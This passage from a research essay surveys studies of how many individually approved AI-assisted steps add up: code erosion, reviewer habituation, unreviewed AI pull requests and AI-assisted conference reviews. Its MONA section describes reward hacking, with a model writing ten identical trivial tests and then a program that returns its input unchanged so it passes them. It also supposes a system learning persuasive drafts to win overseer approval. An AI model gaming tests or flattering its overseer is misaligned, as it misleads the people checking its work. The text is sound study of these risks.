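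Newer models did not always write tidier code. Among OpenAI's models, average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7, a small difference given how much scores varied between problems. These mixed results make it risky to predict how later models will do.

### Design choices that no step reveals

The agents in that benchmark had to decide how to organise their programs, and nobody asked them to justify the decision. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, reports that Konrad and colleagues used the term *vibe architecting* for coding agents making architectural decisions that nobody reviews as such. Konrad and colleagues showed that changing only the wording of a prompt can produce systems with different structures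 for the same task.

Sagenschneider measured the size of this effect. An agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 received sixty change requests, each of which added or revised a business rule in a small web application for a pet clinic. The agent worked in one of two architectures. In the first, built on the common Java framework Spring, a new rule was another statement in an existing function. In the second, built on a framework called OfficeFloor, a new rule was a new function connected to the others. The agent completed ten runs in each architecture under each of five sets of working conditions, making 6,000 changes in total.

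Four of the conditions were outside controls: the bare request, a request for well-structured code, an automatic quality check that could trigger one round of tidying, and a prompt that disclosed the formula for scoring the structure. To measure how much these controls affected each architecture, Sagenschneider divided the difference between the highest and lowest condition averages for each measurement by the overall mean. If a measurement's overall mean is 10 and its averages range from 8 to 12 across the four conditions, this *intervention spread* is 0.4. If they range only from 9.5 to 10.5 in the other architecture, its spread is 0.1, and the ratio between the two spreads is 4.

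For measurements of total complexity, the ratio was close to 1. For eleven measurements of where the complexity ended up, such as how concentrated it was in a few files, the ratio ranged from 2.7 to 10.0. The sixty rules needed about the same amount of complexity whatever the instructions, but the instructions strongly affected how it was arranged in Spring and hardly affected this in OfficeFloor.

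Approving each step does not include approving the standing instruction, which somebody writes once and which then influences every change that follows. A reviewer who approves one new rule for the pet clinic can check whether the rule works, but cannot see from that change how a differently worded instruction would have arranged all sixty. The insurer's clerks are in the same position because they approve letters drafted by a system whose instructions somebody else writes.

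In the fifth condition, a second AI agent reviewed every change. It saw the request and the edited code and commented on the structure, and the first agent then revised its work. Only this condition changed how the OfficeFloor version was arranged, concentrating its complexity in fewer places. No person took part, but the result suggests that reviewing each change can influence the whole program. A reviewer who applies the same preferences to sixty changes pushes the program towards them each time, even if nobody has decided that it should go that way.

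With the review, as with the other interventions, strict correctness, which requires every test so far to pass, fell in most comparisons, even though each rule worked in over 99% of checkpoints. This can happen because small chances of failure accumulate. If sixty rules each have an independent 99% chance of working, all sixty work only 55% of the time. Someone who approved the rules one by one would be right 99 times in 100, but the application would still contain a fault almost half the time. At 99.9% per rule, all sixty would work 94% of the time. Real faults are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but a pass rate that is excellent for a single step may be poor for a long series.

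Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, so the finding that its structure resists outside pressure deserves some caution. But he also reports that comprehension, cost and time all favoured the more concentrated codebase, which doesn't help his framework. This also complicates the idea of erosion, which treats concentration as damage. People have to decide what counts as worse before they can tell whether a codebase is getting worse, and the two experiments support different answers.

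### One hand-off between developers

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence against a hidden downside to AI-assisted code. The experiment ran in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. It is closer to step approval than the agent benchmarks are, because the tools of that time mostly completed lines of code or answered questions, and the developers decided what to keep.

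In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, each new participant received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI help. Borg and colleagues found no evidence that AI-assisted code was harder to maintain, as the second group's completion time and code quality did not differ significantly between programs changed with AI and those changed without it. In the first phase, AI users had a median reduction in completion time of 30.7%.

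The researchers measured code quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that drops when a program contains warning signs such as overly complicated functions. They increased its sensitivity for the small programs in this experiment. If anything, their analysis suggested a slight improvement when the first developer was a habitual AI user.

Borg and colleagues also describe a six-week experiment with about 100 people at ANZ Bank, in which those who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot produced code with fewer bugs and warning signs. Several field studies suggest the opposite. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the *Echoes of AI* result with work that found growing technical debt.

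The study could have missed a real difference in completion time. If the 151 participants split evenly, only about 38 people extended each kind of code. With the auditor's test from the insurance example, two groups of 38 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of completion times was half their average, AI-assisted code would have had to slow the next developer by about a third for the study to have that chance of detecting it. The researchers also added some noise by largely relying on participants' own estimates of their working time when they did not finish in one sitting.

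The experiment makes a large, immediate penalty from a single AI-assisted change unlikely. A 2% penalty would have been far too small for it to detect, but would compound over many changes like the software team's 1% slowdowns. The experiment provides no evidence that such a small penalty exists, but it cannot rule one out.

Borg and colleagues did not assign AI assistants at random in the first phase either. They let participants work as they preferred, so that participants would stick to the rules, and adjusted for their skill in Java. They did assign the programs to the second developers at random, which prevents those developers' skills from biasing the comparison but can't remove every difference between people who like AI assistants and people who don't.

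The results are easier to reconcile than they first appear because the studies tested different conditions. Borg and colleagues studied a single hand-off, with human developers choosing what to keep. Orlanski and colleagues studied up to eight changes in a row, all written by agents with no human reviewer. An experiment that had people approve several dozen successive AI proposals, then gave the finished program to new developers, would test step approval much more directly than either study.

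### Steps chosen for their joint effect

None of the experiments so far rewarded an AI system for the joint effect of several steps, but ordinary *reinforcement learning* does. In this kind of training, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. Sometimes the highest reward comes from behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

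In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward, from *multi-step reward hacking*. In the multi-step kind, the model follows an undesired strategy over several steps and receives a high total reward, and at least two of the steps were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that total. An approver who looks at only one of those steps may therefore find nothing that explains the result.

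The main example is a task with two steps. A model first reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it, each giving an input and the output a correct program should return. It then writes the program. A second model scores the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how well they cover the problem. The program's reward is mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passes, with a small deduction for length. The test score counts a tenth as much as the program's reward.

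Suppose a model writes ten varied tests and then a program that passes eight of them. Leaving out the deduction for length, it receives 0.1 for the tests and 0.8 for the program, a total of 0.9. If it writes ten correct but trivial tests, it still receives 0.1 for them, but a sloppy program can pass all ten, raising the total to 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the test-writing step according to the total, so it favours trivial tests, although the reviewer gave both sets of tests the same score.

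In symbols, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step i to maximise the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, maximises only

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ.

Here rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᵢᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The model gets credit for preparing later steps well, but only as far as the overseer can see why the preparation helps. Rewards from later steps don't affect how training adjusts the current one. In the test-writing task, the first step would earn 0.1 for either set of tests, so training would not favor the trivial tests for making the program in the second step easier to write.

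Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, on 649 problems and held back 500 for evaluation. They ran each method ten times. After 300 to 400 training steps, the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA were both writing better programs, but the ordinary model's tests already tended to be narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word in a text, its example tests used single words or an empty text, while the MONA model's included whole sentences.

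By about step 500, ordinary reinforcement learning had led to strong reward hacking. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, the model wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the expected output. It then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The tests were correct and the program passed all ten, but it could not sort. The MONA model sorted the list. Over the whole experiment, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the reward it optimised but lower on independent, high-quality tests.

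The example is meant to be easy to understand, not to fool a careful person, and a human reviewer would notice ten identical tests at once. The researchers also prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at simple problems that training would have improved it little. They say this prompt probably affected what it learned. They report the same contrast between the two methods in their other two environments, Loan Application and Camera Dropbox.

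These results come from training with another AI model as the overseer, not from people approving an AI system's work. But they help explain when a person's approval is a good constraint on direction. Suppose the insurer trained its drafting system on the company's profit at the end of the year. A slightly strict draft in January adds almost nothing to profit by itself. But if it helps make strict drafts look normal, clerks may approve much stricter ones by June. Training could then reinforce the January drafts because they made the later ones possible. Every clerk would approve sincerely, but by a standard the system had influenced.

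If the insurer instead rewarded each January draft only on an experienced assessor's opinion of it at the time, the June offers would not lead training to favour drafts that prepare the way for them. Each step of a strategy would have to make sense to the assessor when it was taken. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for their setting. At a given step, a MONA model has an incentive to influence its current situation and the rewards for that step, but not later situations or rewards.

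The approval must, however, be a prediction, not a measurement of how things turned out. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task in Loan Application and used its result as the approval score for the first step, multi-step reward hacking came back. Similarly, an insurer that waited until December to score its January drafts by the profits they had led to would be back to training on profit, even if it called those scores "approval".

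Even when MONA works, it steers a model away from good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing reward hacking as it appears is usually enough.

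MONA also does nothing about single-step reward hacking. In the test-writing task, for example, the program could recognise each of the ten test inputs and return a stored answer. A model rewarded by an overseer also has an incentive to make each action look better to that overseer than it is. The insurer's system could learn to write more persuasive refusals, since a persuasive letter helps win approval for the draft it accompanies. The steps must be small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows in advance how small that is for a very capable system. MONA removes a reason for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that it won't happen, because a model can still stumble on a harmful sequence or carry over a habit from earlier training.

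MONA cannot prevent drift that doesn't come from optimisation. A bias learned from old claims in the training data can persist without any reward for later results. An assessor who scores one draft at a time would miss it, as the clerks do, so the system would keep its two per cent bias under MONA.

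## Field data on the people who approve

Most of the experiments on people lasted only hours, while software teams' logs cover months of approvals and record who reviewed each pull request, when, and with what comments.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. He and colleagues obtained the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, and when.

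The developers who adopted AI early had already been far more productive than the rest, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have exaggerated the tools' effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output after adoption with the same developer's output before it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect is (26 ÷ 20) ÷ (22 ÷ 20), or about 1.18, an 18% increase. Their preferred model does this for everyone at once:

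log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + βAᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i opened in month t, αᵢ is that developer's usual level, and δₜ covers anything that affected all developers that month. Aᵢₜ is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The estimated effect of AI, β, was 0.201, or about 22% more pull requests.

That is an average over new and experienced users. When He and colleagues let the effect grow with use, they found a jump of about 12% at adoption and a total gain of about 46% at the usage levels of April 2026. Actual output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Other reasonable methods put the average effect between 14% and 42%, and one of those estimates was not statistically significant. How much AI contributed is therefore uncertain,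 but reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever caused them.

The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of developers who reviewed code grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI review tool checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues also found that the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people only approved without a comment stayed at about half.

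A constant share of a growing total is still a large increase. Applying those percentages to the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests that the company used to produce:

| What people did with the pull request | Before the growth | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Someone approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
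| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer barely changed. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had time for a fixed amount of detailed review, and most of the additional work received either a silent approval or no human review.

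He and colleagues had no comparison group for these changes in review, so they could only describe them. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. That policy, rather than any change in the reviewers, may explain much of the fall in human review.

Reviewers do not seem to have checked AI-written code less closely than other code. The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and these made up about 90% of all pull requests by the end. After the target took effect, a labelled pull request was as likely to get a human review as an unlabelled one of similar size by the same author in the same month. It received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The decline in scrutiny therefore seems to have affected all of the company's code.

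AI review tools may not fully replace human reviewers. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined public pull requests by AI agents. Among those that had received comments but no formal verdict, 45.2% merged when only review bots had commented, compared with 68.4% when only people had. People may have ignored pull requests that didn't interest them, which would lower the first figure even if the bots reviewed well. But in 60% of the abandoned bot-only pull requests, fewer than a third of the bots' comments raised a significant problem, judging by keywords. A review bot that runs on the same model as the coding tool may also share its blind spots.

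Despite all this, the usual warning signs did not appear. The merge rate hardly moved, and *reverts*, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, became a slightly smaller share of the total. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-labelled work soon afterwards. In the week after a labelled pull request was merged, its author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature there. He and colleagues found no significant difference between the two increases, so these developers were busier in general rather than just fixing more bugs.

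He and colleagues caution that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because "the gate itself has changed". A company that approves more readily will merge more of whatever it receives. Reverts and later fixes are better evidence, since a fault that slips past a lenient reviewer can still break something. These measures suggest that quality did not suddenly collapse. But developers revert a change when they notice that it has done damage, and when code loses its structure gradually, as it did in the old telephone switch, there is no particular change to revert. The measures also miss undiscovered faults, and more code now goes in that only its author has read.

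### Reviewers who approve more over time

Attention could also fade without any extra work. *Habituation at the Gate* examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public code projects on GitHub between January and July 2025. The researchers split each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal parts and pooled the matching parts across people. Between the first tenth and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews contained only comments.

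Those figures compare the two extremes. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%, and 28% of reviewers became less approving. Over the ten parts, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

If people had become more lenient, they would have approved more human-written code too. The researchers therefore collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects and compared approval rates among the 728 people who had reviewed both kinds. In January, these reviewers approved the agents' work in 30.7% of reviews and human work in 37.8%. By June, the rate for human work had dropped to 29.1%, and the rate for the agents' work was about ten points higher. But these are monthly rates for the whole group, and different members may have been active in January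 and in June. Only 26 people had enough reviews of the agents' work in both an earlier and a later period to be tracked individually.

### Justified trust, backlog or habituation

The rise has three plausible explanations. The agents' work may have deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have put pressure on reviewers, or repeated approval may have dulled their attention, an effect called habituation.

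The researchers leaned towards habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments, with a correlation of −0.556. They reasoned that a reviewer with good reason for more trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely someone inspects, because a careful reader finds less to criticize in better code. The correlation also partly results from how GitHub records reviews. A reviewer can approve, request changes or only comment, so someone who approves where she would once have left a comment raises her approval rate and lowers her comment count with a single decision.

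Justified trust is hard to rule out, because the companies behind the agents updated them during 2025. If better agents were the whole explanation, approval should have tracked the date. The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the reviewer's number of past agent reviews. The number of past reviews predicted approval, and the date hardly did. This evidence is limited because the two predictors rise together for each reviewer, and for many reviewers the data included only a dozen or so reviews.

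Trust can also become justified through experience. A team that works with an agent learns which tasks it does well, words its requests better and writes down the project's rules for it. The agent's pull requests then improve as the team gains experience, whatever the date. The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed about the same, but size doesn't reliably show how difficult a change is. If teams learned to give the agents the easy jobs, people would be left with harder ones on average, which would lower the approval rate of human-written code, and that rate did fall.

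There is also some evidence of a backlog. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Most of the wait was probably time in a queue, but the logs do not record how long anyone spent reading. Wait time had almost no correlation with approval, though it is only a rough sign of how much other work a reviewer had. The evidence for a backlog is stronger at the company that doubled its output, where the load per reviewer is known.

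Two of the researchers then looked for habituation in the wording of the comments. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) analysed 10,104 comments from the same group of reviewers. If the reviewers were becoming habituated, their comments should have become vaguer and more repetitive. Yu and colleagues measured the variety and unpredictability of the vocabulary, the references to particular pieces of code and the requests for action, and none of the four declined steadily. The average comment was 17.6 words in people's earliest reviews and 17.5 in their latest.

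Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as specific as before. We would expect this if reviewers read everything and found less to criticise, but equally if they read some pull requests properly and approved the rest without reading them properly, because those approvals leave no comments to analyse.

Yu and colleagues did find one change when they converted each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A person's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than they would have if the same comments had been split at random. They interpreted this as a change in personal style, but a reviewer who moves to another part of a project also starts writing about different things. A program trained on these differences to tell a person's earlier comments from their later ones scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, only slightly better than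 the 0.71 achieved by always guessing "late". Approval rates also tended to change before comments began mentioning particular code more or less often, so monitoring the wording of comments would probably give a team no early warning of rising approval.

None of these tests measured how good the code was when people approved it. Suppose one of the insurer's clerks approves 70 of every 100 drafts unchanged in January and 80 in June. If 70 drafts were sound in January and 80 in June, she may be checking as well as ever. If only 70 were sound in both months, she is now approving at least ten bad drafts per 100. Her approval log would look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart someone would have to re-read drafts from both months without knowing what she had decided.

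### How much AI-written code anyone else reviews

How often a second person looks at AI-written code depends on which projects a researcher counts. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They identified AI use from traces such as the signature that some tools add to a change. By the end, 17% of pull requests had such traces, which is a minimum for AI use because many tools leave none.

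Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests that had no traces of AI, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors. In June 2026 the weighted rates were 78.2% without traces of AI and 78.1% with them.

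For example, one project might have 50 regular contributors and merge 100 AI-assisted pull requests, of which people review 80. Another might have two contributors and also merge 100, of which people review 40. Counting every pull request equally gives a review rate of 60%. Weighting the projects by their number of contributors gives 78.5%, because the second project hardly counts. The weighted figure describes the kind of project most contributors work in, and it suggests that they treat AI-assisted code much like any other code. The unweighted figure is more relevant to how much unreviewed code enters software, since a small team with many agents can produce as much of it as a large team.

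Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026, and in June people reviewed about 20% of their work. In projects that were active throughout the study, the June figure was 44%, closer to the roughly 50% of early 2024. The researchers defined these accounts only by volume, so they do not know how many relied on AI.

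Among the other accounts, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell from an average of 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 by June 2026 for pull requests without traces of AI, and to 1.44 for those with them. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of declining attention, but their monthly figures suggest that larger pull requests account for most of the drop. The average reviewed pull request without traces of AI grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while the comments on it fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. Those with traces of AI averaged about 770 lines and also received about 1.1 comments. Some of the added lines may need little attention, because the counts include automatically generated files.

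In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap, using an extended version of the dataset behind the study of 400 reviewers. Of the merged pull requests that people made with an AI agent and submitted themselves, 79.0% had no comments or reviews from anyone else. The figure was 19.8% for merged pull requests made without an agent in the same projects and period.

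The two groups may have contained different kinds of work. Gao and colleagues suggest that people used agents mainly for easy tasks, but they did not test this. The largest gap was among authors who had written none of the project's existing code. Nearly 87% of their merged AI-assisted pull requests had no feedback from anyone else, and on average these merged in just over four hours. Only people with special permission can merge code on GitHub, and it would be strange for them to accept strangers' code so casually, so many of these authors may have been insiders merging their own work under a second username. Gao and colleagues did not match up usernames that belonged to the same person.

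People nearly always responded when an agent submitted a pull request through its own account. Of the requests that developers had merged or closed, only 1.3% had no human comment or review, and 55.3% were merged. Perhaps colleagues assume that a person who submits AI-written code under their own name has already checked it. If so, the only approval comes from the author, who chose the task and wants it finished.

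Gao's figure of 79% without outside feedback is hard to reconcile with Bodkin's data for June 2026, in which people reviewed 71% of AI-assisted pull requests. The teams studied different projects and periods and identified AI use differently, so neither figure is a reliable rate for AI-written code in general.

### What an approval record can show

A comment on a line of code is good evidence that somebody read that line, but an approval without comments shows only that somebody with permission accepted the change. Timing can sometimes prove that a reviewer did not read a change, for example if she approved 600 new lines four seconds after opening them. A long wait does not prove that anyone read it, because a pull request that was open for 13 hours may have had only two minutes of attention.

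Someone can also read a change without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. A reviewer with those gaps could look at every line and still miss a fault. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is one person's account of his research, not of his approvals, but an approval log would not show such a habit.

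For these reasons, Bodkin and colleagues warn that steady review figures are no evidence of good understanding and that falling ones do not prove poor understanding. They propose that auditors directly question the people responsible for a piece of work. An insurer can see from a log which clerk approved a refusal and when, but someone would have to ask her to find out whether she could explain why the claimant's policy excluded the damage.

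## Field data on what the approved steps added up to

Questioning a clerk can show whether she understood one refusal, but to find out where thousands of approvals have led, someone has to measure the result. Researchers have done this for open-source codebases, a large conference and most of natural science. There are also accounts of two single firms, although one is simulated and the other disputes the account. In each case it matters whether anyone saw the change, whether anyone wanted it and whether it did harm. If the insurer's letters grew longer over a year without anyone deciding they should, that would be drift, but perhaps no claimant would be worse off.

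### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor lets a team store standing instructions for the AI system in a file inside the project. The project's log records when that file first appeared, which gives researchers an adoption date. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) used these files to find 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025.

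To find similar projects that had not adopted Cursor, they estimated how likely each project was to adopt it in a given month, based on the project's age and its activity over the previous months. Using several months of activity separates a growing project from a shrinking one of the same size. They matched each adopter with the three non-adopters in the same programming language whose estimates were closest. Many non-adopters matched more than one adopter, so there were only 1,380 distinct controls.

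He and colleagues used the controls and the adopters' own earlier months to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor. The estimated effect is the difference between that prediction and what happened. The comparison of developers at the company that doubled its output worked in a similar way.

In the first month after adoption, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted. The gain disappeared after two months, but the problems that came with the code remained. Warnings from SonarQube, a tool that flags likely bugs, security weaknesses and untidy code without running the program, rose by 30.3%. Complexity, which SonarQube measures by adding up how hard each part of the code is to follow, rose by 41.6%. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

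Most of the extra warnings seem to come from the extra code. In a second analysis, He and colleagues tracked how code size, warnings, complexity and output affected each other from month to month. A codebase that was 10% larger had about 8% more warnings, and after they allowed for size, projects with Cursor had no more warnings than the others. In the same way, if the insurer took on 30% more customers, its clerks would make about 30% more mistakes while working as carefully as before. The developers presumably wanted the new features and so chose the growth, but not the warnings that came with it.

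Complexity was still 9% higher with Cursor after the researchers allowed for size. Probably nobody wanted this increase, and it would have been hard to spot. If a programmer's own version of a change had eleven conditions, a version that was 9% more complex would have twelve, and a reviewer would be right to accept either. A reviewer who ran SonarQube on every change could have seen each new warning, but an increase this small shows up only when someone pools many changes, as with the insurer's two per cent. Of the study's findings, the increase in complexity is the best candidate for drift made up of acceptable steps.

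The added complexity probably does some harm. According to the same analysis, doubling a codebase's complexity cuts the number of lines developers add in the next month by about 39%, and doubling its warnings cuts it by about 33%. The paper gives these reductions as 64.5% and 50.3%, but its coefficients imply that those are the gains from halving complexity or warnings. On that estimate, the 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the number of lines added by about 22%, and the 9% rise that codebase size does not explain would reduce it by about 6%.

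That is too little to explain why the early gains vanished, since Cursor raised output to nearly three times its former level in the same model. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. Developers continued to add more code than predicted in months when they were still editing their Cursor instructions.

The study has no data on review. The median project had three contributors and had received 18 pull requests in total, so the developer who asked Cursor for a change was probably often the only person who approved it. Nobody re-read the accepted changes to judge whether each was sound, and a second reader might have rejected some of them. The researchers think that companies with compulsory review and testing might avoid part of the damage. The revert rate stayed flat at the company that doubled its output, but that rate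 would not reflect a 9% increase in code complexity. Some control projects probably also used other AI tools without leaving a trace, so the figures compare Cursor with ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, not with work done without AI.

### Newer agents and the architecture of the code

Newer agents write whole pull requests, and a person usually decides whether to merge each one, so their use is closer to approving steps. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to projects that had received at least ten pull requests from such agents, using data up to November 2025. They separated the 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool from the 117 that already used an AI code editor.

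| Projects that adopted | Lines added per month | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (He and colleagues) | +28.6% | +30.3% | +41.6% |
| Agents as their first AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | +76.6% | +17.7% | +34.9% |
| Agents after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | −6.3% (not significant) | +19.0% (not significant) | +42.9% |

Complexity therefore rose with newer tools too, as expected from the benchmark in which agents kept extending their own code. But the last row is odd, because developers in those projects added no more code than predicted and complexity still rose by 43%. Perhaps agents replaced simple code with complicated code. These projects may also have already been on a different path, since their complexity was significantly above the prediction two months before the agents arrived. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning, but too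 isolated to show that the method's assumptions clearly fail. The result for the 401 projects deserves more weight because that group had 606 controls, while the group in the last row had only 73.

A codebase can become more complex line by line while its main parts still fit together well. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects that had adopted AI agents with 77 that had not, from six months before adoption to six months after. Each month they used the tool Arcan to count four kinds of architectural fault. Most were circular dependencies, in which parts of a program depend on each other, directly or through other parts. After adoption, the number of faults hardly changed (+1.1%), while the code grew by 12.8%.

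The number of faults per thousand lines therefore fell by an estimated 6.7%. This rate can fall without anyone fixing a fault. A project with 150 faults in 50,000 lines has 3 per thousand. If it grows to 56,400 lines and keeps the same 150 faults, it has about 2.7. A team that tracked only the rate would conclude that its architecture was improving.

The steady count is still fairly good news, because it suggests that the agents' changes over half a year did not add up to a more tangled program. But the estimate is imprecise, as its published p-value implies that anything from an 8% fall to an 11% rise would fit the data. Arcan also failed on about a fifth of the monthly snapshots. Larsen and Moghaddam could not compare the projects with their developers' intended architecture, because such designs are not available for open-source projects on this scale.

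### Conference reviews that a person submitted

At ICLR, the machine-learning conference, a person submits every review and is responsible for it. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' chances of acceptance there. They could analyse all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted for 2024 because ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

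The researchers ran the peer reviews through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. To measure how often it wrongly flagged human writing, they also ran it on reviews from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged 1.7% of them. Subtracting that rate gave the estimate that 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. Nearly half of the papers had received at least one flagged review.

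They then compared reviews of the same paper, so that differences between papers could not explain a gap. The AI-assisted reviews scored 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Reviewers may give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so no single review can be 0.14 points too generous. The average would rise by that much if one AI-assisted review in seven gave a 6 instead of a 5.

Latona and colleagues matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had only human reviews and whose other scores were identical. For example, a paper with a 5 and a 6 from people and an 8 from an AI-assisted reviewer might be matched with one scored 5, 6 and 5. The papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher. Across roughly 2,600 such papers, that comes to about 80 acceptances, out of some 2,260 for the whole conference. If the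 organisers accept a roughly fixed number of papers, those 80 displaced other papers.

Reviewers decided individually to use an AI system, and no organiser seems to have decided to be more generous to the papers they reviewed. The conference's senior chairs help calibrate recommendations across papers, but they had no reliable way to know which reviews had AI help. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a test of 18 detection programs on nearly 789,000 AI-written reviews, which showed how hard it is to identify an individual AI-written review.

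The harm is less certain. The extra generosity may have rescued good papers as often as it let in weak ones, and Latona and colleagues did not measure the quality of the reviews. It was still unfair, because two equally good papers had different chances of acceptance depending on whether one reviewer used AI. But AI may not have shifted the scores at all. If lenient reviewers were more likely to use it, they might have given the same scores without it.

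More recent studies do not settle this. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) linked AI use to higher scores more often than to lower ones. Reviewers seemed to use AI mainly for summaries and clearer wording, not for judging whether a paper was sound. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that papers written with AI help received lower ratings overall, but that AI-assisted reviews rated them more leniently. Acceptance rates were also higher where the chair had used AI to write the *metareview*, the summary that recommends a decision. Here too, lenient chairs may be more likely to use AI.

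Some reviewers may now contribute very little to their reviews. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an industry estimate, not peer reviewed, that AI systems wrote about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) offers only indirect evidence of the quality of such reviews, because its models reviewed the papers with no person involved. Human reviewers scored accepted ICLR 2026 papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. With GPT-5 the gap was 0.87 points, and with the Llama and Qwen models it almost disappeared, because they gave high scores to good and bad papers alike.

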